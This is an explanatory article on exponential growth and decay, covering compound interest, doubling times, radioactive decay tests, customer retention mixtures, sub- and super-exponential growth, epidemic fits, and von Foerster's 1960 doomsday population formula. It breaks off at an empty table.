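# Exponential growth and decay: how the model works, why it fails over long horizons, and how well it fits real data

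## How a constant rate of growth produces an exponential curve

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same fraction of its current size in every period of equal length. Money in a savings account grows this way while the interest rate stays constant, and so does a colony of bacteria while its food lasts. In exponential decay, the quantity shrinks by the same fraction each period, as when a radioactive sample loses the same fraction of its remaining atoms every year.

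The exponential model assumes that a quantity's proportional growth rate, which is its change per unit of time divided by its current size, is constant. The curve follows mathematically from this assumption, so whether the model suits a real quantity depends on whether its rate stays constant.

### A fixed fraction in each period

Put 100 dollars in an account that pays 10% a year. After one year the balance is 110 dollars. The second year's interest is 11 dollars, because the bank now pays 10% of 110. Write x(n) for the balance after n years, x0 for the opening balance and g for the fraction the bank adds each year. Then

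x(n+1) = x(n) + g·x(n) = (1 + g)·x(n).

Each year multiplies the balance by 1 + g, so n years multiply it by 1 + g a total of n times:

x(n) = x0·(1 + g)^n.

A biology textbook chapter, Macmillan's *Populations Grow Multiplicatively, but the Multiplier Can Change*, applies the same rule to animals and plants, replacing the balance with the number of individuals. The increase gets larger each period as long as the multiplier stays the same.

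Donella Meadows, a systems scientist, worked out the bank example for several interest rates in *Thinking in Systems* (2008). At 10%, $100 becomes $313.84 after twelve years. With a flat payment of $10 a year, the balance would be only $220. The other $93.84 is interest on earlier interest. At 2%, the balance reaches $126.82, compared with $124 from flat payments of $2 a year. Over a short span, slow exponential growth looks almost like a straight line.

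### Shortening the period

Interest can be added once a year, but births and new customers arrive throughout the year. *Differential Equations*, a calculus chapter from the University of Colorado, includes a bank advertisement that shows the effect of adding interest more often. The bank offers 6% a year with monthly compounding, so it pays 0.5% each month. On $100, the first month's interest is 50 cents and the twelfth month's is about 53 cents. The balance after a year is $106.17, so the bank can advertise an "effective" rate of 6.17%. Daily compounding would bring the balance to $106.183, and even more frequent compounding could not raise it above $106.184.

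That limit can be derived by splitting the year into m equal parts and paying interest of r/m in each. After t years the opening sum has grown by a factor of (1 + r/m)^(mt). As m increases, this factor approaches e^(rt), where e is a constant, about 2.71828. According to *The number e*, an article in the MacTutor history of mathematics archive, Jacob Bernoulli came upon the constant in 1683 through this problem. At 100% interest, one unit of money grows in a year to 2 with annual compounding, 2.25 with half-yearly, 2.61 with monthly and 2.715 with daily. Bernoulli proved that the limit lies between 2 and 3.

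The same step turns the discrete rule into a differential equation. In a short time Δt the quantity gains about r·x·Δt. Divide by Δt, let Δt shrink towards zero, and the result is

dx/dt = r·x, with solution x(t) = x0·e^(rt).

The derivative of x0·e^(rt) is r times x0·e^(rt), so this function satisfies dx/dt = rx. It is the only solution with starting value x0. If y is any function with dy/dt = ry, then the derivative of y·e^(−rt) is (ry − ry)·e^(−rt), which is zero. So y·e^(−rt) is constant, and y must equal its starting value times e^(rt).

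The two versions describe the same curve when g = e^r − 1, or equivalently r = ln(1 + g), where ln is the natural logarithm. Confusing g with r causes little error at 2% but much more at higher rates. An example in *Differential Equations* starts with 100,000 individuals and a continuous rate of 0.3 a year, which gives 332,012 after four years. Reading the 0.3 as 30% growth each year gives 285,610.

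### Doubling time and the logarithmic axis

A growing quantity has doubled when e^(rT) = 2, so the doubling time is T = ln 2 / r, or about 0.693/r. The starting size has dropped out of the formula. An exponential takes as long to go from 100 to 200 as from a million to two million. (For a decaying quantity the matching measure is the half-life, the time it takes to halve.)

| Growth per year, g | Continuous rate, r | Doubling time in years | 70 ÷ percentage |
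|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.995% | 69.7 | 70 |
| 2% | 1.98% | 35.0 | 35 |
| 7% | 6.77% | 10.2 | 10 |
| 20% | 18.2% | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| 100% | 69.3% | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The last column uses a shortcut that Meadows recommends, dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate. It works because ln 2 is close to 0.70 and r and g are nearly equal when both are small. At 20% growth, the result is already 8% too low.

Doubling times make the difference between growth rates easier to grasp. In 35 years, something that grows 2% a year doubles once, while something that grows 20% a year doubles more than nine times, to about 590 times its original size. Historians read a problem on a Babylonian clay tablet from about 2000 to 1700 BC as a question about how long a loan takes to double at compound interest. The tablet omits the rate, but if the rate was 20%, as was usual on other tablets, its answer of 3 years and 283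 days is five days short of the true figure in a 360-day year.

Taking the logarithm of both sides of the solution gives

ln x(t) = ln x0 + r·t,

which is the equation of a straight line with slope r. Hence the habit of plotting growth on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal ratios: the step from 10 to 100 takes up as much room as the step from 100 to 1,000. An exponential is straight on such an axis. If the proportional growth rate falls, the line bends down, and if the rate rises, it bends up. On an ordinary axis both kinds of change are hard to see, because nearly any accelerating curve looks like any other.

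An ecology textbook chapter, *Exponential growth and decay*, applies this to the muskox of Nunivak Island in Alaska. David Spencer of the Bureau of Sport Fisheries and Wildlife counted 49 animals there in 1947 and 514 in 1965. The natural logarithm of 514/49, divided by 18 years, gives r of about 0.13, or roughly 14% a year, and a doubling time of 5.3 years. This rate is an average, since an exponential curve can be drawn through any two counts. Checking whether the rate was constant would require the counts in between.

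### Exponential does not mean fast

Growth is exponential in the technical sense when its proportional rate stays constant, whether that rate is high or low, although in everyday speech the word often means "very fast". A town that grows 1% a year is growing exponentially, though it takes about seventy years to double. A company that starts with a million customers and gains a million more every year is growing quickly but not exponentially, because its proportional growth falls from 100% in the first year to 50% in the second and 33% in the third, and keeps falling.

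A quantity that grows by a constant percentage eventually overtakes one that grows by equal amounts, whatever their starting rates, but this can take a long time. If two quantities both begin at 100, and one grows 1% a year while the other gains 10 units a year, the first pulls ahead only in year 364.

Accelerating growth is not necessarily exponential either. The function t² gains more in each period than in the one before, but its proportional growth rate is 2/t, which shrinks over time. *Differential Equations* gives a more extreme example, comparing x^50 with e^x. At x = 100, x^50 is larger by 56 orders of magnitude. By x = 300 it is smaller, and by x = 500 it is a negligible fraction of e^x.

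Malthus made exponential growth famous by contrasting it with linear growth. *An Essay on The Principle of Population* (1798) argued that population, "when unchecked, increased in a geometrical ratio" (exponentially), while food increased in an arithmetical one (linearly). An exercise in the Colorado text starts with 7 million people in 1798 and enough food for all of them. The population grows at 2.8% a year, and the food supply grows by enough for another 280,000 people each year. After 25 years both have doubled, so food per head has hardly changed. After 50 years there is food for 21 million and a population of 28 million, and after a century there is food for 35 million and a population of 115 million. The arithmetic is correct, but the forecast is weak because it assumes that both rules would hold for a hundred years.

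### Stocks and flows

A stock is a total at one moment, such as the water in a bathtub or all the code a company has written so far. A flow is the amount that arrives or leaves per period, such as gallons per minute or the code written this month. Meadows uses the bathtub to show that closing the drain raises the level just as well as opening the tap, a point people often miss.

People regularly quote growth rates for one and apply them to the other, so it matters how the two relate. Suppose a flow starts at F0 and grows at the continuous rate r, and the stock starts at S0 and loses nothing. Adding up the flow gives

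S(t) = S0 + (F0/r)·(e^(rt) − 1).

The stock's own proportional growth rate is the flow divided by the stock, which works out as

r / [1 + (r·S0/F0 − 1)·e^(−rt)].

As time passes, e^(−rt) goes to zero and the expression goes to r, so the stock ends up growing at the same rate as the flow. Before that, the two growth rates can differ widely, in either direction. The table shows one stock that begins large and one that begins small. In both cases, the flow is 100 units in the first year and grows 20% a year.

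| Year | Added in the year | Growth of a stock that began at 2,000 | Growth of a stock that began at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5.0% | 100% |
| 6 | 249 | 9.1% | 29.5% |
| 11 | 619 | 13.5% | 23.0% |
| 21 | 3,834 | 18.5% | 20.4% |

So a large old stock can appear to accelerate for decades, and a young one to slow down, even though the flow into each has always grown at the same rate. If wear or deletion removes a constant fraction d of the stock each year, the stock approaches F/(r + d), which is smaller than it would be without losses but still grows at r.

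### Where proportional growth comes from

A quantity can grow in proportion to its size only if its size affects how fast it grows. Meadows describes this as a feedback loop, in which a change in a stock alters the flows into or out of it. A reinforcing loop causes further change in the same direction, while a balancing loop opposes the change, as when a thermostat turns on the furnace in a cold room.

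A bank account is the clearest reinforcing loop, because the bank pays a fixed percentage of the balance as interest. Reproduction works similarly, since a larger rabbit population has more parents. In an economy, factories produce goods, the owners invest part of the proceeds in new factories, and output grows again. A service whose users recruit other users can follow the same pattern. If every ten users bring in one newcomer a month, 1,000 users bring in 100 in the first month, and the resulting 1,100 bring in 110 in the second. That ratio holds only while invitations keep reaching people who have not joined.

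A constant inflow from outside behaves differently. Peter Turchin, an ecologist, made the comparison in *Does population ecology have general laws?* (2001) by imagining that organisms could arise from dirty laundry, as people in the Middle Ages believed of mice. The growth equation would then be

dN/dt = S + rN,

where N is the number of organisms and S is the constant rate at which new ones appear. While N is small the S term dominates and the population grows in a straight line. The equation has serious uses, for example for a habitat that animals keep entering from somewhere else. It also fits a service that buys users with a fixed advertising budget. If advertising brings in 100 users a month and existing users bring in 10% of their own number, then advertising supplies most of the growth until the service has 1,000 users, and recruitment does after that. Early growth in such a service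 says little about whether recruitment works.

### What has to stay constant

In a population with no migration, the only flows are births and deaths. Let b be births per head per year and d deaths per head per year. Then

dN/dt = bN − dN = (b − d)·N, so r = b − d.

Births form a reinforcing loop and deaths a balancing one, and r is the birth rate minus the death rate. Meadows reports that in 2007 the world had 6.6 billion people, with 21 births and 9 deaths per thousand people a year. That makes r equal to 0.012 and the doubling time 58 years. With 30 deaths per thousand, r would be −0.009 and the population would shrink. The same split applies to customers gained and lost per existing customer, or machines bought and scrapped per machine in use.

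Because r is the birth rate minus the death rate, a change in either one can change r by a larger proportion. If births fell from 21 per thousand to 15, a drop of less than a third, and deaths stayed the same, r would halve and the doubling time would rise from 58 years to 116.

For r to stay constant, the following have to hold:

- Additions per head do not change as the quantity grows. The thousandth rabbit finds as much food as the tenth.
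- Losses per head do not change either, so crowding brings no extra disease or predators.
- Nothing enters or leaves in amounts unrelated to the quantity's size.
- The mix of members is stable. A population with an unusual number of young adults will have a high birth rate for a while and then lose it.
- Outside conditions, such as climate, prices or competitors, have no lasting trend.

In principle b and d could also change in step and leave their difference alone, but nothing makes them do so.

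Textbook statements are often stricter than this. The teaching page *Exponential Model* requires continuous reproduction, identical organisms and an environment that is constant in space and time. Turchin shows that much of this is unnecessary. Species that breed once and die follow the discrete rule instead of the continuous one. A population with an age structure grows exponentially once the proportions of the age groups settle. Random variation in individual births doesn't change the expected population size, and if the members spread out over a wider area, the total still follows the same curve. The environment may also fluctuate, as long as its mean and variance stay the same.

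The average size of a population over many possible histories can grow exponentially even when the population shrinks in a typical history. If a population multiplies by 1.5 in a good year and by 0.6 in a bad one, with even odds, the average factor is 1.05, so the expected size grows 5% a year. But one good year and one bad year together multiply the population by 0.9. The typical population therefore shrinks by about 5% a year, while a few lucky ones grow enormous and pull up the average.

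Turchin compares the exponential law to Newton's law of inertia, which describes how a body moves when no force acts on it. Nobody can observe such a body, and nobody can observe a population growing exponentially for long, because growth brings crowding, hunger and disease. Turchin argues that the law still rests on a fact, that organisms come only from other organisms, even though the curve follows from algebra once the rates per head are constant. His argument seems right, but it doesn't show that the rates are constant in any particular case.

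In practice the law serves as a baseline. From the muskox count of 514 in 1965, *Exponential growth and decay* projects 759 animals three years later at an unchanged rate. The 1968 count was 714, about 6% lower. Something on the island could have begun to slow the herd, or the gap could be due to chance variation in births and deaths. One count is not enough to tell which.

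## Exponential decay and how far it has been tested

If there are no births, r = −d in the population equation, and the algebra is the same as for growth with the sign reversed. Physicists can test decay much more severely than growth because radioactive decay is not limited by food or space and can continue for dozens of half-lives.

### A constant chance of loss

Suppose every member of a group has the same chance, λ·Δt, of disappearing during a short time Δt, however long it has already lasted. The constant λ (lambda) is the hazard rate, the chance of loss per unit of time among those still present. Out of N members, about λ·N·Δt disappear during the interval. The same step as for growth then gives

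dN/dt = −λN, with solution N(t) = N0·e^(−λt).

The half-life is T = ln 2 / λ, by the same algebra as for the doubling time, and the average lifetime of a member is 1/λ. Physicists often measure time in these lifetimes, ten of which equal a little over fourteen half-lives. When a group loses a constant fraction c of its members once a period, as with monthly subscriptions, (1 − c)^n of the group remains after n periods. At a loss of 5% a month, half the subscribers are gone after about 13.5 months.

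The chance that a member lasts to age t is S(t) = e^(−λt). For a member that has already reached age s, the chance of lasting a further t is

S(s + t) / S(s) = e^(−λ(s+t)) / e^(−λs) = e^(−λt).

The age s has cancelled. Radioactive cobalt-60 has a half-life of 5.27 years. An atom made yesterday and an atom that has survived for fifty years each have an even chance of lasting another 5.27 years. Mathematicians call such a process memoryless. Conversely, if survivors of every age have the same prospects, the hazard rate is constant and the curve must be exponential. Human mortality is not memoryless, since a ninety-year-old is far more likely to die within the year than a thirty-year-old.

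The formula gives the expected number remaining. Of 100 atoms, 50 remain on average after one half-life, but any count from 40 to 60 would be unremarkable. Lifetimes vary even when every member has the same constant hazard rate. About one in ten is gone within a tenth of the average lifetime, and about one in ten lasts more than 2.3 times the average. For this reason, the course notes *Introduction to Demographic Heterogeneity* warn against inferring differences in risk from differences in outcome.

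### Decay is balancing feedback

Exponential decay comes from a balancing loop, unlike exponential growth, which comes from a reinforcing one. Losses are proportional to the stock, so they shrink as the stock shrinks. A sample of 1,000 atoms loses 500 in the first half-life, 250 in the next and 125 in the one after that.

A decline is faster than exponential when each loss increases the rate of further losses. Suppose a service has 1,000 users and its monthly loss rate is 5% plus half the share of users who have already left, because each departure makes the service less useful to the rest. It loses 50 users in the first month, 71 in the second, 97 in the third and 124 in the fourth. After six months 361 users remain, whereas a steady 5% loss would have left 735. The number leaving each month eventually falls because few users remain, but the percentage leaving keeps rising. On a logarithmic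 axis, this decline curves below the straight line of exponential decay.

### Tests on atomic nuclei

Ernest Rutherford followed the decay of radon-222 for 27 half-lives and in 1911 reported no departure from the exponential. The most thorough later search is *Tests of the Exponential Decay Law at Short and Long Times* (1987), by Norman, Gazes and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory.

For short times they used cobalt-60. A reactor pulse lasting 12.5 milliseconds made the radioactive atoms almost at once, so their ages were nearly identical. They waited 3.5 hours for a short-lived form of the nucleus to decay, then counted gamma rays and looked for ripples in the rate. The whole experiment took place within about a ten-thousandth of a half-life. They found no ripples, and could rule out any larger than 5.6% at the fastest frequency they searched and 0.3% at the slowest.

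For long times they used manganese-56, whose half-life is 2.58 hours. Fewer than one atom in a trillion is left after 40 half-lives, so a sample active enough to measure at the end would overwhelm the detector at the start. The group therefore prepared four samples, with initial activities from a millionth of a curie to 800 curies, and let each decay until the detector could handle it. The weakest covered the period up to 13 half-lives and the strongest covered 34 to about 45. They had to dissolve the strongest sample in acid and purify it chemically, because traces of sodium, iron and cobalt would otherwise have emitted more radiation than the remaining manganese.

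The half-lives measured in the four windows were 2.583, 2.585, 2.576 and 2.573 hours, all agreeing with the accepted value within the errors. This shows that the rate of loss was the same early and late. Because Norman and colleagues scaled the four curves to fit one another, the experiment did not directly measure how much of one batch survived from the first hour to the last.

One claimed departure from exponential decay in nuclei drew wide attention. Physics Today's *Nonexponential nuclear decay* (2008) reports that Yuri Litvinov and coworkers at the GSI institute in Darmstadt saw the decay rate of heavy ions circling in a storage ring rise and fall by 20% every seven seconds. Paul Vetter and colleagues at Berkeley failed to reproduce the effect, but they used neutral atoms in a solid, which Litvinov said would hide the oscillation.

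### Why quantum mechanics predicts departures

The hazard rate is not among the basic assumptions of quantum mechanics. An unstable state, such as an excited atom, has a spread of energies, and the part of the state at each energy oscillates at a frequency proportional to that energy. If ρ(E) describes how the state is spread over energies E, the chance that it is still intact at time t is

P(t) = |∫ ρ(E)·e^(−iEt/ħ) dE|²,

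where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. At the start all the parts are in step and P is 1. As they drift out of step they increasingly cancel, and P falls.

Very early, the parts have hardly drifted apart, and P(t) is close to 1 − (σt/ħ)², where σ is the spread in energy. This curve starts out flat, so the rate of decay begins at zero, whereas an exponential has its full rate from the first instant. Observing the system often enough can keep it on the flat part of the curve and slow its decay, which physicists call the quantum Zeno effect.

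At late times, decay stops being exponential because energy has a lower limit. The formula gives an exact exponential only if ρ(E) is a Breit–Wigner distribution, a bell-like curve whose tail extends to infinitely low energies. Wyrzykowski (2018), in *Analysis of the Breakdown of Exponential Decays of Resonances*, points out that real systems need a lowest energy to have a ground state. Cutting off the tail adds a small term to P that fades as a power of time, such as 1/t³. However small this term is at the start, it eventually dominates, because an exponential eventually drops below any power of time. The hazard rate then falls in proportion to 1/t, so a state that has lasted twice as long is half as likely to decay in the next instant, and the process is no longer memoryless.

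Both effects are extremely hard to see in simple systems. For example, one excited state of hydrogen has a lifetime of 1.6 nanoseconds. The early departure ends within about a billionth of that time, and the late one begins after 125 lifetimes, when the exponential has fallen to about 10^(−54) and essentially no excited atoms remain. So theory gave little reason to expect that Norman's group would find either effect, and their null result doesn't count against the theory.

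### Departures in cold atoms and in dyes

To see the early departure from exponential decay, experimenters needed a system that decays slowly enough at first to observe. In 1997 S. R. Wilkinson and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin reported using very cold sodium atoms held in wells of laser light. The atoms escape by quantum tunnelling, and the group counted how many remained after different times. Physics Today reported that August that the decay curve was flat at first, then fell faster than its final rate, and became exponential after 10 to 15 microseconds. This is the clearest evidence for a departure, because the system is simple enough to compare with theory in detail.

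Observing the late departure from exponential decay required a state with a broad spread of energies, because the power law then begins earlier. Dye molecules in a liquid have such a spread because the solvent broadens their energies. In 2006 Rothe, Hintschich and Monkman published measurements of the light from many such dyes over more than 20 lifetimes after a laser pulse. The light first faded exponentially, then switched to a power law with an exponent between 2 and 4, somewhere between 8 and 20 lifetimes depending on the substance. With an exponent of 2, the light drops by a factor of 4 between 10 and 20 lifetimes, whereas exponential decay would reduce it by a factor of about 22,000.

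In *Quantum Late-Time Decay and Channel Dependence*, Giacosa, Kolbus and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with separate detectors for green and orange light. They measured five dyes and found a power law in two of them after roughly ten lifetimes, when the light had fallen below a thousandth of its peak. For erythrosine B, both detectors gave a lifetime of 0.45 nanoseconds, but the exponent of the power law was 1.56 in the green and 2.02 in the orange. For eosine Y, the exponents were 1.51 and 1.85. The researchers then showed that quantum theory allows the exponent to differ between a state's decay routes, even though the exponential part must have the same lifetime in all of them.

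These results fit the quantum prediction, but they don't establish that the predicted effect caused them. To match the measured exponents, ρ(E) has to rise without limit as the energy approaches its lowest value, and Giacosa and colleagues leave open what could give it that shape. The power-law curve fits the green data better than a sum of two exponentials does, but it still misses by more than chance would explain. Other physicists had already suggested that disorder in the sample, or filtering of the light, could explain the 2006 tails.

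The Kielce group tested several ordinary explanations in a follow-up, *Late-Time Power Laws in Fluorescence Decays* (Giacosa, Kolbus and colleagues, 2026). If decay rates across molecules follow a certain standard distribution, the total light also ends in a power law, but the curve bends too gently to match the data. A formula for energy passing between molecules fitted best when its exponential part vanished, leaving the same gentle curve. Collisions between excited molecules can produce a sharp enough bend, but in the simple version of that process the light should fade in the same way in both colours. The follow-up thus excludes the specific formulas it fitted, but not every possible spread of lifetimes, and such spreads are the most common reason for non-exponential decay outside the laboratory.

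### Mixtures of different rates

Acridine orange, another of the dyes, is a more ordinary case. Giacosa, Kolbus and colleagues (2025), in *Two-exponential decay of Acridine Orange*, found that neither a single exponential nor a power law could describe its light, but a sum of two exponentials fitted well, with lifetimes of 1.73 and 5.95 nanoseconds. Both detectors gave the same two lifetimes, as they should if the sample contains two kinds of excited state that each decay at a constant rate. For erythrosine B, the same fit had given a second lifetime of 5.1 nanoseconds in one colour and 3.4 in the other, so the group rejected a two-part mixture for that dye.

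For example, a company might sign up 10,000 subscribers. Half have a 50% chance of leaving each month, the other half have a 5% chance, and these chances never change.

| Month | High-loss group at start | Low-loss group at start | Total at start | Share of total lost in the month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 27.5% |
| 2 | 2,500 | 4,750 | 7,250 | 20.5% |
| 3 | 1,250 | 4,513 | 5,763 | 14.8% |
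| 4 | 625 | 4,287 | 4,912 | 10.7% |
| 6 | 156 | 3,869 | 4,025 | 6.7% |
| 12 | 2 | 2,844 | 2,846 | 5.0% |

The overall loss rate falls from 27.5% to 5% because the people most likely to leave have left. A manager who extended the first month's rate would expect 211 subscribers at the end of the year, but the company would have 2,703.

*Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) gives the general rule. A group's hazard rate is the average of its subgroups' hazard rates, weighted by their shares of those still present, so it moves towards the rate of the most durable subgroup. Released prisoners are less likely to reoffend the longer they have been out, and former smokers are less likely to relapse the longer they have gone without smoking. Each person's risk may fall with time, but the same pattern appears if some people have a constant high risk and others a constant low one.

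Peter Fader and Bruce Hardie, who study marketing, applied this idea to real subscription records. Fader and Hardie (2007), in *How to Project Customer Retention*, used twelve years of data on two customer segments of one firm. In the "regular" segment, 63% of customers renewed after the first year, but among those who were still there eleven years later, about 95% renewed. An exponential fitted to the first seven years put the number of survivors in year 12 too low by 54% for that segment and by 30% for the "high end" one. Their own model supposes that each customer renews with a fixed probability, which varies from customer to customer according to a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1). The resulting renewal rate in year t is

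(b + t − 1) / (a + b + t − 1),

where a and b set the shape of the distribution. The rate rises every year, although no individual's probability changes. With the same seven years of data, the model overshot the number of survivors in year 12 by only 2% and 4%.

Ignoring the mixture can cause large valuation errors. *Customer-Base Valuation in a Contractual Setting* (Fader and Hardie, 2010) describes a hypothetical firm in which a third of new customers renew with probability 0.9 each year and the rest with probability 0.5. The firm adds 10,000 customers a year, and each pays $100 a year. After five years, a valuation based on the firm's overall renewal rate of 69% puts the future payments of current customers at $4.9 million. Tracking the two groups separately gives $7.9 million, so the single rate undervalues the payments by 38%.

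The good forecasts do not prove that each customer's probability of leaving stays fixed. Losses could fall because the customers are a mixture with different probabilities, because they grow more loyal, or both. In *"How to Project Customer Retention" Revisited*, Fader, Hardie and colleagues (2018) refitted the original model to the same data with the fitting period shortened to five years. It still did well for the regular segment but failed for the high-end one. They then let each customer's chance of leaving change over time. Where it changed, it rose more often than it fell, which is the opposite of growing loyalty, and differences between customers still mattered more than changes within them.

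### Sums of growing exponentials

In growth, a mixture makes the total speed up, because the fastest-growing part takes up a larger and larger share of it. Let part i grow at a constant continuous rate r_i and make up a share w_i of the total. The total's growth rate R is the weighted average, the sum of w_i·r_i. A part's share rises if it grows faster than the average and falls otherwise, according to

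dw_i/dt = w_i·(r_i − R).

Multiplying by r_i and adding up over the parts gives

dR/dt = (sum of w_i·r_i²) − R²,

and the right-hand side is the variance of the growth rates, weighted by share. This result, due to the demographer Nathan Keyfitz, means that the total accelerates as long as its parts grow at different rates. It also covers decay, where each r_i is negative. R then moves up towards zero, which is the slowing loss in the subscriber table.

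*Introduction to Demographic Heterogeneity* considers two countries, one with 200 million people growing 0.75% a year and the other with 50 million growing 3.5%. Their combined population initially grows 1.3% a year. At that rate it would reach 479 million after 50 years, but projecting each country separately gives a total of 579 million, growing 2.1% a year. The combined rate rises, although neither country's own rate changes, because the faster-growing country goes from a fifth of the total to half.

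Differences in survival chances within a single population can affect growth in a similar way. *Demographic Heterogeneity, Cohort Selection, and Population Growth* compares a population whose members differ in their chance of survival with a uniform one that has the same average chance at birth. The mixed population has a higher long-run growth rate because its hardier members come to dominate it. In slow-growing populations, its rate can be double that of the uniform one.

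On a logarithmic axis, a sum of exponentials with different rates always curves upward, whether the parts grow or decay. An upward bend in a total is therefore weak evidence that the growth process has sped up, unless the parts bend upward as well. The total can never grow faster than its fastest part. In the two-country case, the combined growth rate rises fastest after about 50 years, when the populations are equal, and then rises more slowly as it approaches 3.5%.

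## Feedback that is weaker or stronger than proportional

A total made of several parts can speed up even though every part grows at a constant rate. A single quantity can also speed up or slow down, if its proportional growth rate depends on its own size. The simplest equation for this raises the size to a power p:

dx/dt = k·x^p,

where k is a positive constant. The proportional growth rate is then k·x^(p−1). If p is 1, that rate is just k and the growth is exponential. If p is below 1 the rate falls as x gets larger, and the growth is sub-exponential. If p is above 1 the rate rises with x, and the growth is super-exponential.

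### Solving the equation

For any p other than 1, divide both sides by x^p and integrate from the start to time t. The result is

x(t) = [x0^(1−p) + (1−p)·k·t]^(1/(1−p)).

When p is below 1, the bracket grows linearly with time, and x is a fixed power of the bracket. After a long time, x therefore grows polynomially, like t^(1/(1−p)). This is linear growth for p = 0, t^2 for p = 0.5, and t^10 for p = 0.9. x never levels off at a ceiling, as it does in saturating growth.

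When p is above 1, the bracket shrinks in a straight line and the power outside it is negative. The bracket reaches zero, and x therefore reaches infinity, at time

t* = 1 / (k·(p−1)·x0^(p−1)).

Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth because the curve is a hyperbola when p = 2. No physical quantity can be infinite, so any fit of such a curve to real data must fail before t*.

All three quantities in the table start at x0 = 1 with k = 0.1, so each initially grows at 10% per period.

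| Time | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |
| 50 | 12.3 | 148 | no value |

With p = 2, the first doubling takes 5 periods, the second 2.5 and the third 1.25. The times keep halving, so all the doublings together take 10 periods. With p = 0.5, each doubling takes about 1.41 times as long as the one before. The doubling time is constant only when p = 1.

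Small departures of p from 1 take a while to matter. With the same k and x0, p = 0.9 gives 2.59 after 10 periods, p = 1 gives 2.72 and p = 1.1 gives 2.87. Noisy data covering one or two doublings could not distinguish the three cases. After 50 periods the values are 58, 148 and 1,024, and after 100 they are 1,024, about 22,000 and infinity.

### Why p would be exactly 1

Growth is exponential only when p = 1, so a claim of exponential growth needs a reason for that value. The usual reason is that the members of the group act independently. If bacterial cells don't affect one another, two colonies in separate dishes produce as many new cells in total as one colony of their combined size. If growth depends on size alone and always adds up this way, it has to be proportional to size. Merging two equal groups would double their combined growth if p were 2 and cut it by 29% if p were 0.5.

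Dollars in a bank account and bacteria with plenty of food meet this condition. It is much less obvious that users of a messaging service or engineers in an industry do.

Crowding pushes p below 1 because each member then adds less. Growth only at an edge does the same. A patch of mould that spreads only at its rim grows in proportion to the rim's length, which is proportional to the square root of the patch's area, so p is 0.5 and the area grows with the square of time. For a solid lump that grows at its surface, p is 2/3. Diminishing returns have a similar effect. A factory owner who keeps adding machines without hiring more workers gets less out of each new machine, and so has less to reinvest per machine.

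Network effects push p above 1. If a messaging service becomes more useful as more people join, each existing user may bring in more newcomers than before. Ideas can do the same when they raise the output of the people who have them, as when engineers use faster computers to design even faster ones. Buyers who chase rising prices can create a similar loop in a bubble.

Economic output and the number of patents rise more than proportionally with a city's population, as a power of about 1.1 to 1.2, according to *How the geometry of cities determines urban scaling laws*, while the length of roads and electrical cables rises less than proportionally, as a power of about 0.8 to 0.9. With an exponent of 1.15, a city twice as large produces about 11% more per person. But a city's own growth would be super-exponential only if the extra output fed back into growth in the same proportion, and comparing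 cities of different sizes doesn't test that.

### Early epidemics

Standard epidemic models begin with exponential growth, because each patient infects the same average number of people while almost everyone is still susceptible. Viboud, Simonsen and Chowell (2015) checked this in *A generalized-growth model to characterize the early ascending phase of infectious disease* by fitting the power equation to the early rise of 20 outbreaks. In their version, the generalised-growth model, x is the cumulative number of cases and p lies between 0 and 1. They used roughly the first three to five generations of infection, where a generation is the time one round of patients takes to infect the next.

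| Outbreak | Estimated p | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza, San Francisco, 1918 | 0.98 | 0.91–1.0 |
| Smallpox, Khulna (Bangladesh), 1972 | 0.95 | 0.85–1.0 |
| Plague, Bombay, 1905–06 | 0.86 | 0.68–1.0 |
| Measles, London, 1948 | 0.51 | 0.47–0.55 |
| Foot-and-mouth disease, Uruguay, 2001 | 0.42 | 0.27–0.58 |
| Ebola, Bomi (Liberia), 2014 | 0.14 | 0–0.37 |

The average over all 20 was 0.61. A value of 0.5 means the number of new cases rises in a straight line, and a value near zero means it hardly rises at all.

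Influenza travels through the air and reaches strangers, whereas Ebola and HIV spread through close contact. A patient's close contacts tend to know one another, so the infection soon reaches people who have already caught it and, like the mould, spreads mainly at the edge of each cluster. Viboud and colleagues suggest this explanation, along with people changing their behaviour and health services stepping in early, but their fits can't tell these causes apart. For Ebola alone, p ranged from 0.14 to 0.97 across districts of West Africa, so it is not a fixed property of a virus. The same group had found earlier that the West African epidemic as a whole looked exponential at first, although it consisted of local outbreaks that started at different times and each grew slower than exponentially.

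The evidence for sub-exponential growth is good for many of these outbreaks but weaker than the average suggests. In seven of the 20, the interval for p reaches 1, so exponential growth is also consistent with the data. The model also caps p at 1, so random error can only lower the estimate for a truly exponential outbreak. The intervals allow for chance variation in the counts but not for changes in how completely doctors reported cases.

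Forecasts depend heavily on the exact value of p. With r (the paper's symbol for k) set at 1.5 per day and five cases at the start, p = 0.46 gives about 1,050 cases after 50 days and p = 0.62 gives about 7,950. Most of the 20 intervals for p are wider than the 0.16 difference between these two values.

### The population formula that reached infinity in 2026

In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published an article in *Science* that applied a p above 1 to the human population. In most species, they reasoned, crowding makes life harder for each member. People can communicate and combine their efforts against nature, so a larger population might improve conditions for everyone in it. They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted

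N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where t is the calendar year. This is the solution of the power equation with p of about 2.01, so the proportional growth rate rises almost in step with the population. The typical gap between the formula and the estimates was about 7%.

The formula reaches infinity in mid-November 2026, and the article's title gave the day as Friday the 13th. The population biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke because November 13 was von Foerster's birthday, and that the fitted date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

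Because p is so close to 2, the formula's population always needs about half the remaining time to double, which was about 34 years in 1960. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) puts the formula's doubling time at five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025. The table compares the formula with the actual population. The 1960 figure comes from Gibbs, the 2007 figure from Meadows, and the later ones from the United Nations (2024) and Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), which repeats United Nations projections.

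| Middle of year | Formula, billions | Actual, billions |
|---|---|---|
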